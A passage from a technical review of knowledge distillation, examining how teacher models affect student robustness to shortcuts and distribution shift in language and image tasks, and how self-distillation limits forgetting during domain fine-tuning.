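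The first assumption is a problem because Kannangara and Dutta describe the deviations as unstructured variation rather than systematic bias in the data, and a shortcut is a systematic bias. A teacher that answers "entailment" to all six versions of a pair because the words overlap in all six has no deviation. Its mistake is part of π, which the theorem counts as causal, so the example gets the highest possible weight. The method can detect a shortcut only when a rewrite happens to remove the cue. The second assumption is also doubtful, since difficult examples probably make the teacher less stable and the student less accurate. Kannangara and Dutta suggest checking this correlation but do not report it.

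### How much the paraphrases did alone

The most important comparison is with a control in which the student trained on the same rewritten examples with equal weights. Each table cell gives the DeBERTa student's score and then the Qwen student's, averaged over five runs. Scores are accuracy in the first three rows and F1 in the others.

| Test | Standard distillation | Rewrites, equal weights | Rewrites, invariance weights |
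|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-domain) | 82.0 / 81.9 | 85.3 / 82.5 | 84.7 / 83.2 |
| HANS | 52.3 / 51.7 | 61.0 / 52.8 | 61.5 / 55.0 |
| SNLI | 78.3 / 78.3 | 80.2 / 77.0 | 80.9 / 80.6 |
| SQuAD v2 (in-domain) | 70.6 / 75.5 | 51.5 / 48.0 | 51.4 / 48.8 |
| NewsQA | 39.5 / 16.4 | 54.4 / 19.5 | 55.1 / 20.3 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 / 40.9 | 51.9 / 57.1 | 52.1 / 57.3 |

Under standard distillation, the DeBERTa student scored 70.6 on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but 28.2 on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. Training on the rewritten data alone raised the Natural Questions score to 51.9, and adding invariance weighting brought it to 52.1. The rewritten data also accounted for 95% of the gain on NewsQA and about the same share on HANS. The weighting helped the Qwen student more on language inference, adding 2.2 points on HANS and 3.6 on SNLI.

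The weighting beat equal weights on all 16 out-of-domain scores, by about 1.6 points on average. Much of that margin comes from sentiment classification with Qwen, where scores varied widely between runs and Kannangara and Dutta changed τ and the measure of disagreement to get better results. On language inference, the weighting gave no benefit in a separate test with 5,000 training examples. DeBERTa's HANS score was 53.4 at τ = 1 and 53.9 at τ = 30, where the weights are practically equal. Sharper weighting did help on question answering, where lowering τ from 30 to 0.1 raised the Natural Questions score from 35.5 to 45.3. The weighting may therefore help more on that task than the main experiments showed at τ = 1.

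The HANS gain also shows only that new text can correct a shortcut the developer already knows about. Two of the seven kinds of rewrite for language inference change word overlap and another breaks syntactic shortcuts, which are exactly what HANS tests.

The rewritten data also caused the loss on SQuAD v2, where equal weights and invariance weights both lowered the DeBERTa student's score by about 19 points. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the rewrites moved the training data away from the original kind of text. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the student stopped declining to answer. About half the SQuAD v2 test questions have no answer in the passage, so a student that always answers cannot score much above 50. If the rewriting step dropped or weakened such questions, the student would answer more often, which would lower its score on SQuAD v2 and raise it on tests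 where every question has an answer. Part of the 24-point gain would then come from answering more often rather than from resisting shortcuts.

### What the missing baselines leave open

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a student trained on labels alone or gives the teachers' scores on the out-of-domain tests. Without the teachers' scores, we cannot tell whether students inherit robustness, because a student that scores 52 on Natural Questions might be far below its teacher or above it. The labels-only control would have been easy to run, since every rewrite keeps its correct answer and a student could train on those labels directly. Given how little a teacher added on shortcut tests in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, such a student might well have matched the distilled ones.

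The balance between teacher and label is also unclear. The combined loss requires λ to lie between 0 and 1, but the appendix gives a distillation weight of 5 for DeBERTa and 1 for Qwen. Taken literally, a weight of 1 removes the labels, which would have left the Qwen student with no other training signal when the method reduced the teacher's influence. More likely, the label term had its own fixed weight.

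### Changing the answer instead of the wording

A rewrite that keeps the answer does not stop a student from guessing it from the question alone, because the guess will still be right. Training on reasoning written by a teacher does not necessarily prevent this shortcut either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) warns that small students trained on such reasoning may link question and answer directly, and proposes training them on both correct and faulty reasoning.

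In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) use a language model to edit passages so that the correct answer changes. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, for example, the model changes the year to 1947 and leaves everything else alone. The student trains on both versions with the same question, so it cannot get both right from the question or a memorised fact alone. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had earlier applied the same principle to classification, using pairs of examples on either side of the teacher's decision boundary.

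The procedure keeps an edited passage only if the teacher gives the new answer and the passage makes that answer more predictable than the question alone does. This check removes cases in which the teacher ignores the passage, so the student does not learn to ignore it too. With 32 pairs of examples and T5 students, the method scored 8.8 points higher on exact match than standard distillation on TriviaQA, an in-domain test. Kehelella and Dutta also report gains on three out-of-domain sets, but the baselines there are again forms of distillation on unedited passages. A student trained on the edited passages and their new answers, with no teacher, would show whether the teacher is needed for anything beyond the check.

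## Image classifiers distilled under changed conditions

Misleading cues affect image classifiers as well as language models, and classifiers can also fail when pictures look different from those they trained on. Zhang and colleagues built the ShiftKD benchmark to measure how well distillation works under each problem. They compared more than 30 techniques on five datasets, and their results are less encouraging than those of most papers that propose a new method.

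### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Zhang and colleagues measure diversity shift (new features, such as an unfamiliar drawing style) and correlation shift (a familiar cue that now goes with a different class) with formulas that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2022:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |φ(v) − ψ(v)| dv

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(φ(v) · ψ(v)) · Σ_y |φ(y|v) − ψ(y|v)| dv

Here v is a feature that does not determine the class, such as drawing style. Its frequencies in the training and test sets are φ(v) and ψ(v), and φ(y|v) and ψ(y|v) are the probabilities of class y among images with that feature in each set. The diversity formula covers features that occur in only one set, and the correlation formula covers features that occur in both.

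Suppose half of all digit images are red and half are green, and colour matches the label on 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. Both colours occur in both sets, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of one label falls by 0.75 and the probability of the other rises by 0.75, a total change of 1.5. Each colour has a weight of √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5, so the correlation shift is ½ · (0.5 · 1.5 + 0.5 · 1.5) = 0.75. If the training set instead had only photographs and the test set only cartoons, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0, because the two sets would have no style in common.

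### What the benchmark found

Three of the datasets have mainly diversity shift. PACS has seven kinds of object, shown as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, while OfficeHome and DomainNet have more classes and a similar mix of styles. The other two have correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, hair colour predicts the gender label of a portrait in training but not in testing. In ColorMNIST, colour matches the label for 80% of the digits in one training group, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

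The teacher was the image network ResNet-50, and the student was the smaller ResNet-18. Both started from versions pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives accuracy in the changed conditions.

| Dataset | Student, labels only | Student, plain distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| OfficeHome | 63.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| DomainNet | 34.4 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
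| CelebA-Blond | 83.9 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| ColorMNIST | 11.0 | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Average | 53.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 |

Plain distillation helped on every dataset, but very little under correlation shift. On CelebA-Blond, the teacher was less than a point better than the student, so there was almost no advantage to transfer. On ColorMNIST, guessing between the two classes would score 50% and using only colour would score about 10%, so the teacher and the students were all relying on colour.

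Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 more elaborate methods, most of which train the student to match the teacher's internal representations or the relations between images. None beat plain distillation on all five datasets. Two matched its average of 56.3, and the rest averaged less, one as low as 50.4. On PACS, students that matched the internal representations from one of the teacher's first three blocks of layers scored 71.7 to 75.7, while those that matched the fourth scored 82.1. The early layers probably capture style more than content.

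Altering the training images helped slightly at best when combined with distillation. Random crops, flips and colour changes raised the average from 56.3 to between 57.1 and 57.3. Blending or pasting together pairs of images changed it by a point or less in either direction, and adding random noise lowered it to 45.0.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that soft labels and augmentation help much less under distribution shift, and that soft labels even have the opposite effect. The second claim does not fit their results, since plain distillation beat training on labels alone on all five datasets. Their main results also omit the same students' gains on familiar images, so it is hard to tell how much the benefit shrank.

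The gains also depended on the student. On PACS, distillation improved ResNet-18 by 5.1 points, but the average gain across six student networks was about 1.4 points, and two of them got slightly worse. Replacing the ResNet-50 teacher with a stronger network, which scored 83.3 on PACS, lowered the ResNet-18 student's score from 81.1 to 78.8.

Training settings mattered more than the teacher. The distilled ResNet-18 scored 81.1 on PACS with ImageNet pretraining and 38.2 without it. Switching the optimiser from plain gradient descent to Adam lowered the score from 81.1 to 61.6. A poorly chosen learning rate may explain this second drop, because other researchers have distilled the same network with Adam and reached 83.1.

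Zhang and colleagues tested whether a more robust teacher would help on ColorMNIST by training one with a method designed to ignore cues that vary between training groups. The teacher's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.6%, and its student's from 10.3% to 11.4%. A teacher that is right about a quarter of the time on a two-way choice still mostly relies on colour, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a robust teacher could do. In nearly all of these tests, the teacher had learned the task from the same skewed images as the student.

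### Adversarially fine-tuned teachers

Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues (2022), in *DAFT*, tried to improve the teacher without giving it new data. They argue that ordinary training already produces useful features but the last layer relies on the wrong ones. To illustrate this, they trained a network on pictures of shoes and tops whose background colours nearly always predicted the class. Only 2 of its 32 features closely tracked shape. The network scored 99.9% when the colours still predicted the class and 60% when they didn't.

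Their method has three steps:

1. Train a large teacher in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except its last layer. For each training image, find the small change to the pixels that most raises the teacher's loss, and train the last layer to classify the altered image correctly. A KL term also keeps all the teacher's probabilities on the altered image close to those on the original.
3. Train the student on this teacher's probabilities for the images that it classifies correctly, and on the original teacher's probabilities for the rest.

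The KL term matters because training on altered images alone stabilises only the probability of the correct class. The probabilities of the wrong classes, which give the student information beyond the label, can still vary widely between nearly identical images. Students of teachers trained without the term did not consistently share their teachers' improvement.

In the shoes-and-tops example, step 2 raised accuracy on the changed colours from 60% to 64%, while adversarial training of the whole network lowered it to 58%. The main experiments used a ResNet-152 teacher and five datasets, including PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

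| Student | Labels only | Plain distillation | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 68.3 |

DAFT outperformed training on labels alone by about 6 points for the two smallest students and by 2.6 for the largest. Plain distillation accounts for 4.7 of the 6.3 points gained by ResNet-18, and DAFT never outperformed plain distillation by more than 2.4 points. Plain distillation also helped in the last row, where the teacher and student are the same size (self-distillation).

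These results conflict with ShiftKD less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. On the three datasets that both used, plain distillation improved ResNet-18 by an average of 3.4 points in ShiftKD and 3.6 points in Nasery and colleagues' paper. Their main experiments included no dataset built around a misleading cue, whereas two such datasets lower the ShiftKD averages. Their shoes-and-tops result, a gain of four points on a two-way choice, suggests that the method would not have overcome such cues.

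### Teachers trained on broader data

In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained students only on ImageNet, with CLIP as the teacher. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images from the web with their captions. Such images include paintings, drawings and toys as well as photographs, so CLIP had learned much that the students' training images could not show.

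The method, discrete adversarial distillation, also creates new training images:

1. Rebuild an ImageNet picture with a VQGAN, a network that represents images with a fixed set of visual codes.
2. Find the small change that most raises CLIP's loss on the rebuilt picture, and pass the changed picture through the VQGAN again. This produces a realistic variation instead of pixel noise.
3. Keep the result only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.
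4. Train the student with cross-entropy on the original picture's label and with KL toward CLIP's probabilities on both the original and the generated picture.

The trainer generates the images once and reuses them, so training takes about twice the usual amount of computation. Standard adversarial training, which creates new altered images throughout, takes about 11 times the usual amount.

The table shows results for a ViT-B/16 student, a mid-sized Transformer for images. The last three columns give results on artistic renderings, sketches, and natural photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

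| Training | ImageNet | Renderings | Sketches | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.8 | 27.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 |
| Labels, standard augmentation | 79.9 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| Plain distillation from CLIP | 78.6 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 16.0 |
| Generated images, no distillation | 80.2 | 51.7 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |
| CLIP, the teacher | 79.9 | 87.7 | 61.6 | 64.2 |

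Averaged over the three shifted tests, standard augmentation gave 29.2, the generated images without distillation 37.7, and the full method 47.7. The images and the teacher's predictions each contributed about half of the gain. In Kannangara and Dutta's language experiments, by contrast, the rewritten text accounted for nearly all of the gain. CLIP's predictions probably mattered more here because CLIP could already recognise a sketch of a dog, while the student's training data contained few sketches.

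The student improved most on the kinds of images its teacher handled well. CLIP is fairly weak on images damaged by blur, noise or simulated snow, and on a test of such images the student had an error score of 53.2. This was little better than the 54.5 from standard augmentation and worse than the 44.7 from a rival method that used no teacher. Replacing the CLIP teacher with a less robust version of CLIP lowered the student's score on renderings from 65.1 to 48.7 but raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.6 to 81.2.

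Small students became more robust but did worse in the training domain. When ResNet-34 was trained with CLIP as its teacher instead of on labels alone, its ImageNet score fell from 66.5 to 63.6, while its score on renderings rose from 32.4 to 46.0.

### Robust teachers and skewed training images

A broadly trained teacher helps only if the student's training images include some on which the teacher's knowledge makes a difference. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, using a CLIP teacher and a very small Transformer student. In one task, they trained the student to classify portraits as male or female using only young blond women and older men who were not blond. They then tested it on every combination of age, hair colour and gender.

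The teacher scored 91.9% on its worst group, but the student trained on the teacher's probabilities scored only 53.4% on its own worst group. Of the 2,351 test portraits that the teacher and student classified differently, 96% came from groups missing from the training set. A student trained on labels alone scored 57.8% on its worst group, so distillation from a robust teacher gave no measurable protection. As with word overlap in text, the cue matched the correct answer in every training example.

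Popp and colleagues then used a diffusion model, which generates images, to edit the training portraits until teacher and student disagreed. The edits minimise s² + (1 − t)², where s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the intended class. If both give 0.95, the value is 0.905, but if the teacher gives 0.95 and the student 0.10, it falls to 0.0125. The method therefore tends to produce pictures such as a young blond man whom the teacher recognises as male but the student does not, and nobody has to know in advance that the student uses hair colour as a shortcut.

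Adding these pictures raised the student's accuracy on its hardest group from 53.4% to 88.2%. The method did less well on harder tasks. With water birds photographed only on water and land birds only on land, this accuracy rose from 13.0% to 39.5%, while the teacher scored 93.8%. On sports photographs taken in new places, it rose from 37.7% to 58.7%, compared with 95.7% for the teacher.

Ordinary augmentation also helped much more here than in ShiftKD. Stronger crops, flips and blending of images raised accuracy on the hardest group of birds from 13.0% to 37.2% without any generated pictures. This is probably because CLIP can label unusual images correctly, so the student learns more from it when the training set is more varied. When the ColorMNIST teacher in ShiftKD classifies by colour, more varied images mostly produce more wrong targets.

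### How much to adapt the teacher

A developer who starts from a large general model must also decide how far to adapt it to the task before distillation. In *On Good Practices for Task-Specific Distillation of Large Pretrained Models*, Marrie, Arbel and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning the whole teacher with training only a new prediction head, the last part of the network, while keeping the rest frozen. The teacher was a large version of DINOv2, Meta's family of models trained on unlabelled images, and the student was the smallest version.

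The table covers six classification tasks and three segmentation tasks, in which the model labels every pixel. Classification is scored by accuracy, and segmentation by the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The first number in each pair is for the teacher with only a new head, and the second is for the fully fine-tuned teacher.

| Task | Teacher's score | Student's score | Best student without teacher |
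|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 82.9 / 83.9 | 80.5 / 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Sketches | 80.4 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Clip art | 85.3 / 85.9 | 83.4 / 82.5 | 81.8 |
| Bird species | 91.3 / 91.5 | 89.7 / 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Aircraft models | 87.8 / 94.0 | 89.2 / 88.9 | 87.8 |
| Textures | 85.5 / 85.8 | 83.4 / 81.5 | 82.1 |
| ADE20K (segmentation) | 47.8 / 57.4 | 50.7 / 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Cityscapes (segmentation) | 70.4 / 78.6 | 74.0 / 76.3 | 75.8 |
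| Pascal VOC (segmentation) | 82.7 / 88.0 | 85.5 / 84.8 | 84.6 |

Full fine-tuning made the teacher more accurate on every task, but the teacher with only a new head produced the better student on seven of nine tasks and tied on ADE20K. The fully fine-tuned teacher produced the better student only on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, perhaps because the frozen model had been so much weaker there. Marrie and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning destroys some of the general knowledge that makes a pretrained model a good teacher. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that it distorts a network's features.

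These experiments did not test robustness to changed conditions. Each student was trained and tested on the same kind of image. Even in the three DomainNet tasks, a student trained on paintings was tested on other paintings, not sketches. The results show that a less specialised teacher helps a student within its training domain, but whether it also protects the student outside that domain is still unknown.

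### Students that are already general

The results from 2022 and 2023 come mostly from students pretrained only on ImageNet or not at all. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Knowledge Distillation from Vision Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, compared such students with small versions of DINOv2 and EVA-02, which had much broader pretraining. They trained them on street scenes from a computer game and tested them on real photographs from three datasets. In their plain distillation, the student learned the task while matching the teacher's internal features. The table gives average scores on the real photographs.

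| Student | No teacher | Plain distillation | Two-stage method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ImageNet only | 37.2 | 46.4 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Medium, ImageNet only | 44.2 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Small DINOv2 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| Medium DINOv2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 61.1 |
| Small EVA-02 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 46.6 |
| Medium EVA-02 | 56.2 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 56.7 |

Plain distillation raised the ImageNet students' scores by 5.7 and 9.2 points and lowered the others' by up to a point. On street scenes in snow, fog, rain or darkness, it changed the broadly pretrained students' scores by between −1.6 and +0.9 points. These students had already learned much of what the teacher could offer, which probably explains much of why some studies report large gains from a general teacher and others report none.

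In the two-stage method, the student learns from the teacher before it learns the task. In the first stage, it learns to match the teacher's features without labels, first on ImageNet and then on the game scenes. In the second, the trainer freezes the student's main network and trains only the part that turns its features into a labelled picture. Lv and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere when the student is trained on both at once, because the labels pull it toward details of the game scenes.

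Their tests with the small ImageNet student support this. Learning from the teacher before learning the task raised the score from 46.4 to 50.9, and adding the ImageNet step raised it to 53.1. A more elaborate way of matching features added about one point, and freezing the main network added only 0.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from the order of training and from distilling on general images as well as task images, just as distilling on general text helped in the language experiments.

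The small ImageNet student's best result, 54.1, only about matched the 53.9 of the small DINOv2 model fine-tuned without a teacher. Meta had already distilled that model from its largest DINOv2 model. A developer who can start from such a student gets most of the protection before fine-tuning, and the two-stage method adds one or two points.

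## A company assistant taught by its own earlier version

In most of the image experiments, the teacher was larger than the student or had trained on more varied pictures. A teacher that only has to preserve old abilities needs neither advantage, because the student's own earlier version already has them. The translation researchers used frozen copies of the student this way, as did Marek and colleagues with small language models. In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried the same approach on a problem many companies face, building an assistant that knows the firm's internal documents and still does what users ask.

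### Learning the documents

The company started with Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and to reason. It used two tests, a set of questions about its internal documents and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a required format or length.

Fine-tuning on documents alone might erase the second ability, so Thinking Machines mixed in general chat. It had no access to Qwen's original training data, so it took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had the untuned Qwen3-8B answer them. After fine-tuning on the mixture, it ran a repair stage of on-policy distillation on Tulu 3 prompts, with the untuned Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This stage did not use the documents.

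| Stage | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone lowered the IFEval score by 40 points. Adding the chat data reduced the drop to 6 points, and the on-policy repair reduced it to 2, so most of the protection came before the on-policy stage. However, the untuned model had written the chat answers, which means that training on the mixture was already a form of sequence-level distillation from the student's earlier version, on general prompts.

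The repair also raised the document score by 5 points, although it used no documents. Thinking Machines describes this as transfer between chat ability and knowledge. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had stored the facts but damaged the model's ability to answer questions with them. The company did find that training on raw documents made the model worse even at answering questions.

Simpler remedies worked less well. Training on chat data did not fully preserve the IFEval score at any proportion, even when the model trained on chat alone. With LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added parameters, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some ability to follow instructions.

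The experiment used one model, one firm's private documents and one test of general ability. Thinking Machines reports the repair only for the 70–30 mixture with the 8B teacher, so the experiment does not show whether a larger teacher would have done better or worse at that stage.

### Why the smaller model's text worked better

Thinking Machines compared two sources for the chat data and found that answers from the untuned Qwen3-8B preserved chat ability better than answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. The company gives no figures, but the result fits the mathematics of SFT.

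Suppose the untuned 8B model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). If it also writes the training text, the tokens appear in the text with those frequencies. The average gradient, student minus target, is then zero, and training on the text leaves the model unchanged. If document training moves the model away from its original state, training on the same text moves it back, which is why Thinking Machines describes the chat data as a forward KL penalty. If a larger model with probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) writes the text, the average gradient is (−0.20, 0.05, 0.15) from the first step, so the student has to learn the larger model's habits while it learns the documents. That might be worthwhile for improving the student's chat, but the aim here was to keep its chat unchanged.

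The gradient averages zero, but individual updates can be large. When the text contains the second token, for example, the gradient is (0.50, −0.70, 0.20). Thinking Machines tested the effect by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts. The model's IFEval score fell, and the company reports that this happened at any practical learning rate. It attributes the drop to each batch being a slightly unrepresentative sample. The updates move the model away from its starting point, and the fixed text then no longer matches what the model would write.

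On-policy distillation avoids this because it compares the two models' probabilities for each token. While these match, the difference is zero whichever token the student writes. If the student drifts, the text it writes reflects the drift, and training on the frozen teacher's probabilities for that text corrects it.

### Testing the repair on other tasks

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared the repair recipe with their own method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, on choosing the right software tool for a request, and on clinical questions. Each table cell gives the score on the new task, then the average over six tests of general ability.

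| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair by the untuned model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The repair left the new skills intact and recovered between about 45% and 80% of the lost general ability. After chemistry training, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, and the repair raised it only to 52.9. The repair was less complete than in Thinking Machines' experiment, where the assistant had lost much less ability because the chat data had already prevented most of the loss.

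Shenfeld and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, is meant to prevent the loss. The teacher and the student are copies of the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains an expert's answer to the question and a request to answer in its own way. The student answers without that help and learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation. The researchers present the method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice.

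The teacher solved 42% of the tool-use examples without the expert's answer in its prompt and, unsurprisingly, all of them with it. The KL divergence between each model's predictions and those of the untuned model is more informative. It was 1.26 for the model after SFT and 0.68 for the teacher. The teacher thus expresses the expert's solution in wording closer to the untuned model's own, so the student has less to change.

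Self-distilled students lost at most 1.0 point on the general average, but scores on individual tests changed more. After chemistry training, the self-distilled student scored 7.5 points lower than the untuned model on IFEval and 3.1 points higher on a coding test.

The method also taught new facts. The researchers trained models on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the original training data ended. On direct questions, self-distillation scored 89% and SFT 80%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

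On the tool-use task, off-policy distillation from the same teacher beat SFT but did worse than on-policy distillation. A second test compared choices of teacher parameters, and a slowly updated average of the student's past parameters worked best. A frozen copy of the original model kept training stable but gave weaker results because it included nothing the student had learned. Using the student's current parameters made training unstable because random changes in the student fed back into its own targets.

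The method requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt, which small models do poorly. On chemistry, a 3B model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while the 7B model gained 4 points and a 14B model gained 7, so the small models that most need protection benefit least. Training also took about four times as long as SFT, and students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text.

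Adding the labelled answers to the loss may help smaller models. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three models of roughly three to four billion parameters on five subjects. They first rewrote the training answers in a style closer to the model's own, then combined SFT on those answers with on-policy distillation from the original model, which had the answer in its prompt. The average relative gains over SFT were 23.2% in subject accuracy and 10.2% in IFEval scores, though IFEval scores stayed below those of the untuned models. The researchers argue that, without the answer in its prompt, the original model can make it harder for a student to learn the subject.

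### A larger teacher with extra instructions

If a small model is a poor teacher for itself, a larger model can teach it instead. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a safety prompt, a set of instructions for classifying content such as hate speech. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, answered the same examples without the instructions, and training with reverse KL moved its probabilities toward the 7B model's. The goal was for the student to behave as if it had the instructions, without needing them in each prompt.

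The researchers then tested the student on medical exam questions unrelated to its training. It kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than a student distilled off-policy with forward KL. It also did better on the safety test.

The medical test had 500 questions, so 4 points is about 20 answers, roughly the margin of error on a single score. The two students also differed in both who wrote the text and the direction of KL, as in the standard recipes that Haffoudhi and colleagues compared. The result shows that a teacher more than twice the student's size can pass on a narrow skill without harming an unrelated one, but without a 3B teacher for comparison, it doesn't show that the larger size helped.

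The researchers also used an 8B teacher to raise the mathematics scores of 4B and 1.7B students, but they reported no other scores for that experiment. In their tests of forgetting, teacher and student were the same size, and the teacher's prompt contained lessons from earlier attempts at mathematics problems or simple games. IFEval scores fell by at most 0.6 points with on-policy distillation and 2.2 with off-policy distillation. Training lasted only 50 steps, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Ye and colleagues found that a teacher that changes with the student is unstable. On a box-pushing puzzle, the student scored 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a continuously updated one.

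In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a teacher made from the student's own base model with an external one. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the new subject, with extra weight on tokens to which the untuned model gave low probability and a penalty for moving away from that model's predictions. A fresh copy of the untuned model then learned from this teacher by on-policy distillation. (Other researchers have used copies trained by SFT or RLVR as teachers in mathematics.) The table shows the results for questions about financial reports.

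| Training | Finance | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 57.8 |
| SFT | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| External teacher, off-policy | 55.5 | 53.0 |
| Same-size teacher, off-policy | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Same-size teacher, on-policy | 59.5 | 55.2 |

The same-size teacher beat the external one on both measures, and the full on-policy method also did so in medicine and law. But part of that method's lead came from using the student's text. In the off-policy comparison, the same-size teacher led by 2.1 points on finance and only 0.8 on general ability. Differences of that size on the general tests are hard to interpret because the paper reports averages of 57.8, 58.1 and 59.3 for the untuned model in its three sets of results, when the model's score should not depend on the new subject.

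The method took 1.7 times as much computing time as SFT, while the external teacher took 2.6 times as much. When its penalty was made five times stronger, the general average rose from 55.2 to 55.7, but the finance score fell from 59.5 to 57.6, and in one medical example the teacher never learned the correct drug interaction.

### Correcting the earlier model's predictions

All of these methods need the student to generate text during training. *Minifinetuning*, the NVIDIA method that sets each target between the untuned model's prediction and the correct token, instead trains on fixed documents and suits small datasets of about 500 to 4,000 documents.

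A setting called τ, usually 0.25, determines how far the target moves toward the correct token. Suppose the untuned model gives three tokens probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the second is correct. The method shrinks all three by the same factor and adds the freed probability to the second token, choosing the factor so that the second leads the first by τ. The target becomes about (0.36, 0.61, 0.03), whereas ordinary fine-tuning would use (0, 1, 0). If the first token were correct instead, the method would raise its probability by τ, to 0.95, and shrink the others. At τ = 1 the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

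The NVIDIA researchers measured the percentage by which perplexity improved on the new subject and the percentage by which it worsened on general web text. The table gives both figures, in that order, for models trained on legal documents.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.4 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 5.2 |
| LoRA | 5.2 / 1.2 | 9.9 / 5.0 |
| Corrected self-distillation | 5.1 / 0.4 | 9.7 / 1.5 |
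| Plain fine-tuning with general text mixed in | 5.4 / 0.2 | 11.3 / 1.0 |

The corrected targets removed about 70% of the general loss and gave up about a fifth of the gain. Mixing in general text did better on both counts, but it needs suitable general text, which the corrected targets were designed to do without.

Another experiment tested which tokens cause the damage. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the researchers distilled the untuned model's predictions wherever its first choice was right and trained on the correct token alone wherever it was wrong. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this reduced the gain from 16.9% to 10.8% and raised the general loss from 0.9% to 1.1%. Softening the targets where the untuned model was wrong cut the general loss to 0.5%, which suggests that training hard on surprising tokens causes much of the harm.

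These changes in perplexity are small, and the study did not test which abilities the models kept. Thinking Machines' assistant lost almost half its IFEval score after training on documents, and a change in perplexity on web text would not necessarily reveal such a loss.

### A smaller learning rate

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate, which requires no teacher. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a paper accepted at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that many reports of severe forgetting come from learning rates that were too high. Earlier studies often used rates between 5 and 20 millionths, while Lin and colleagues used one millionth.

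They fine-tuned models on two tasks that open models do badly. MedCalc, with about 10,000 examples, involves calculating a medical score from a patient note. The other task was sorting 49,000 pairs of shopping queries and products by how well they match. They measured general ability as the average of IFEval, a mathematics test and a coding test. Lower learning rates largely preserved general ability and usually gave similar results on the new task. When the training answers contained only a label, without reasoning, a learning rate of 5 millionths preserved general ability about as well as one millionth.

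Their theory gives an upper limit on the general loss for a fixed gain on the new task. If the gain is Δ and the step size is λ, the limit is

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

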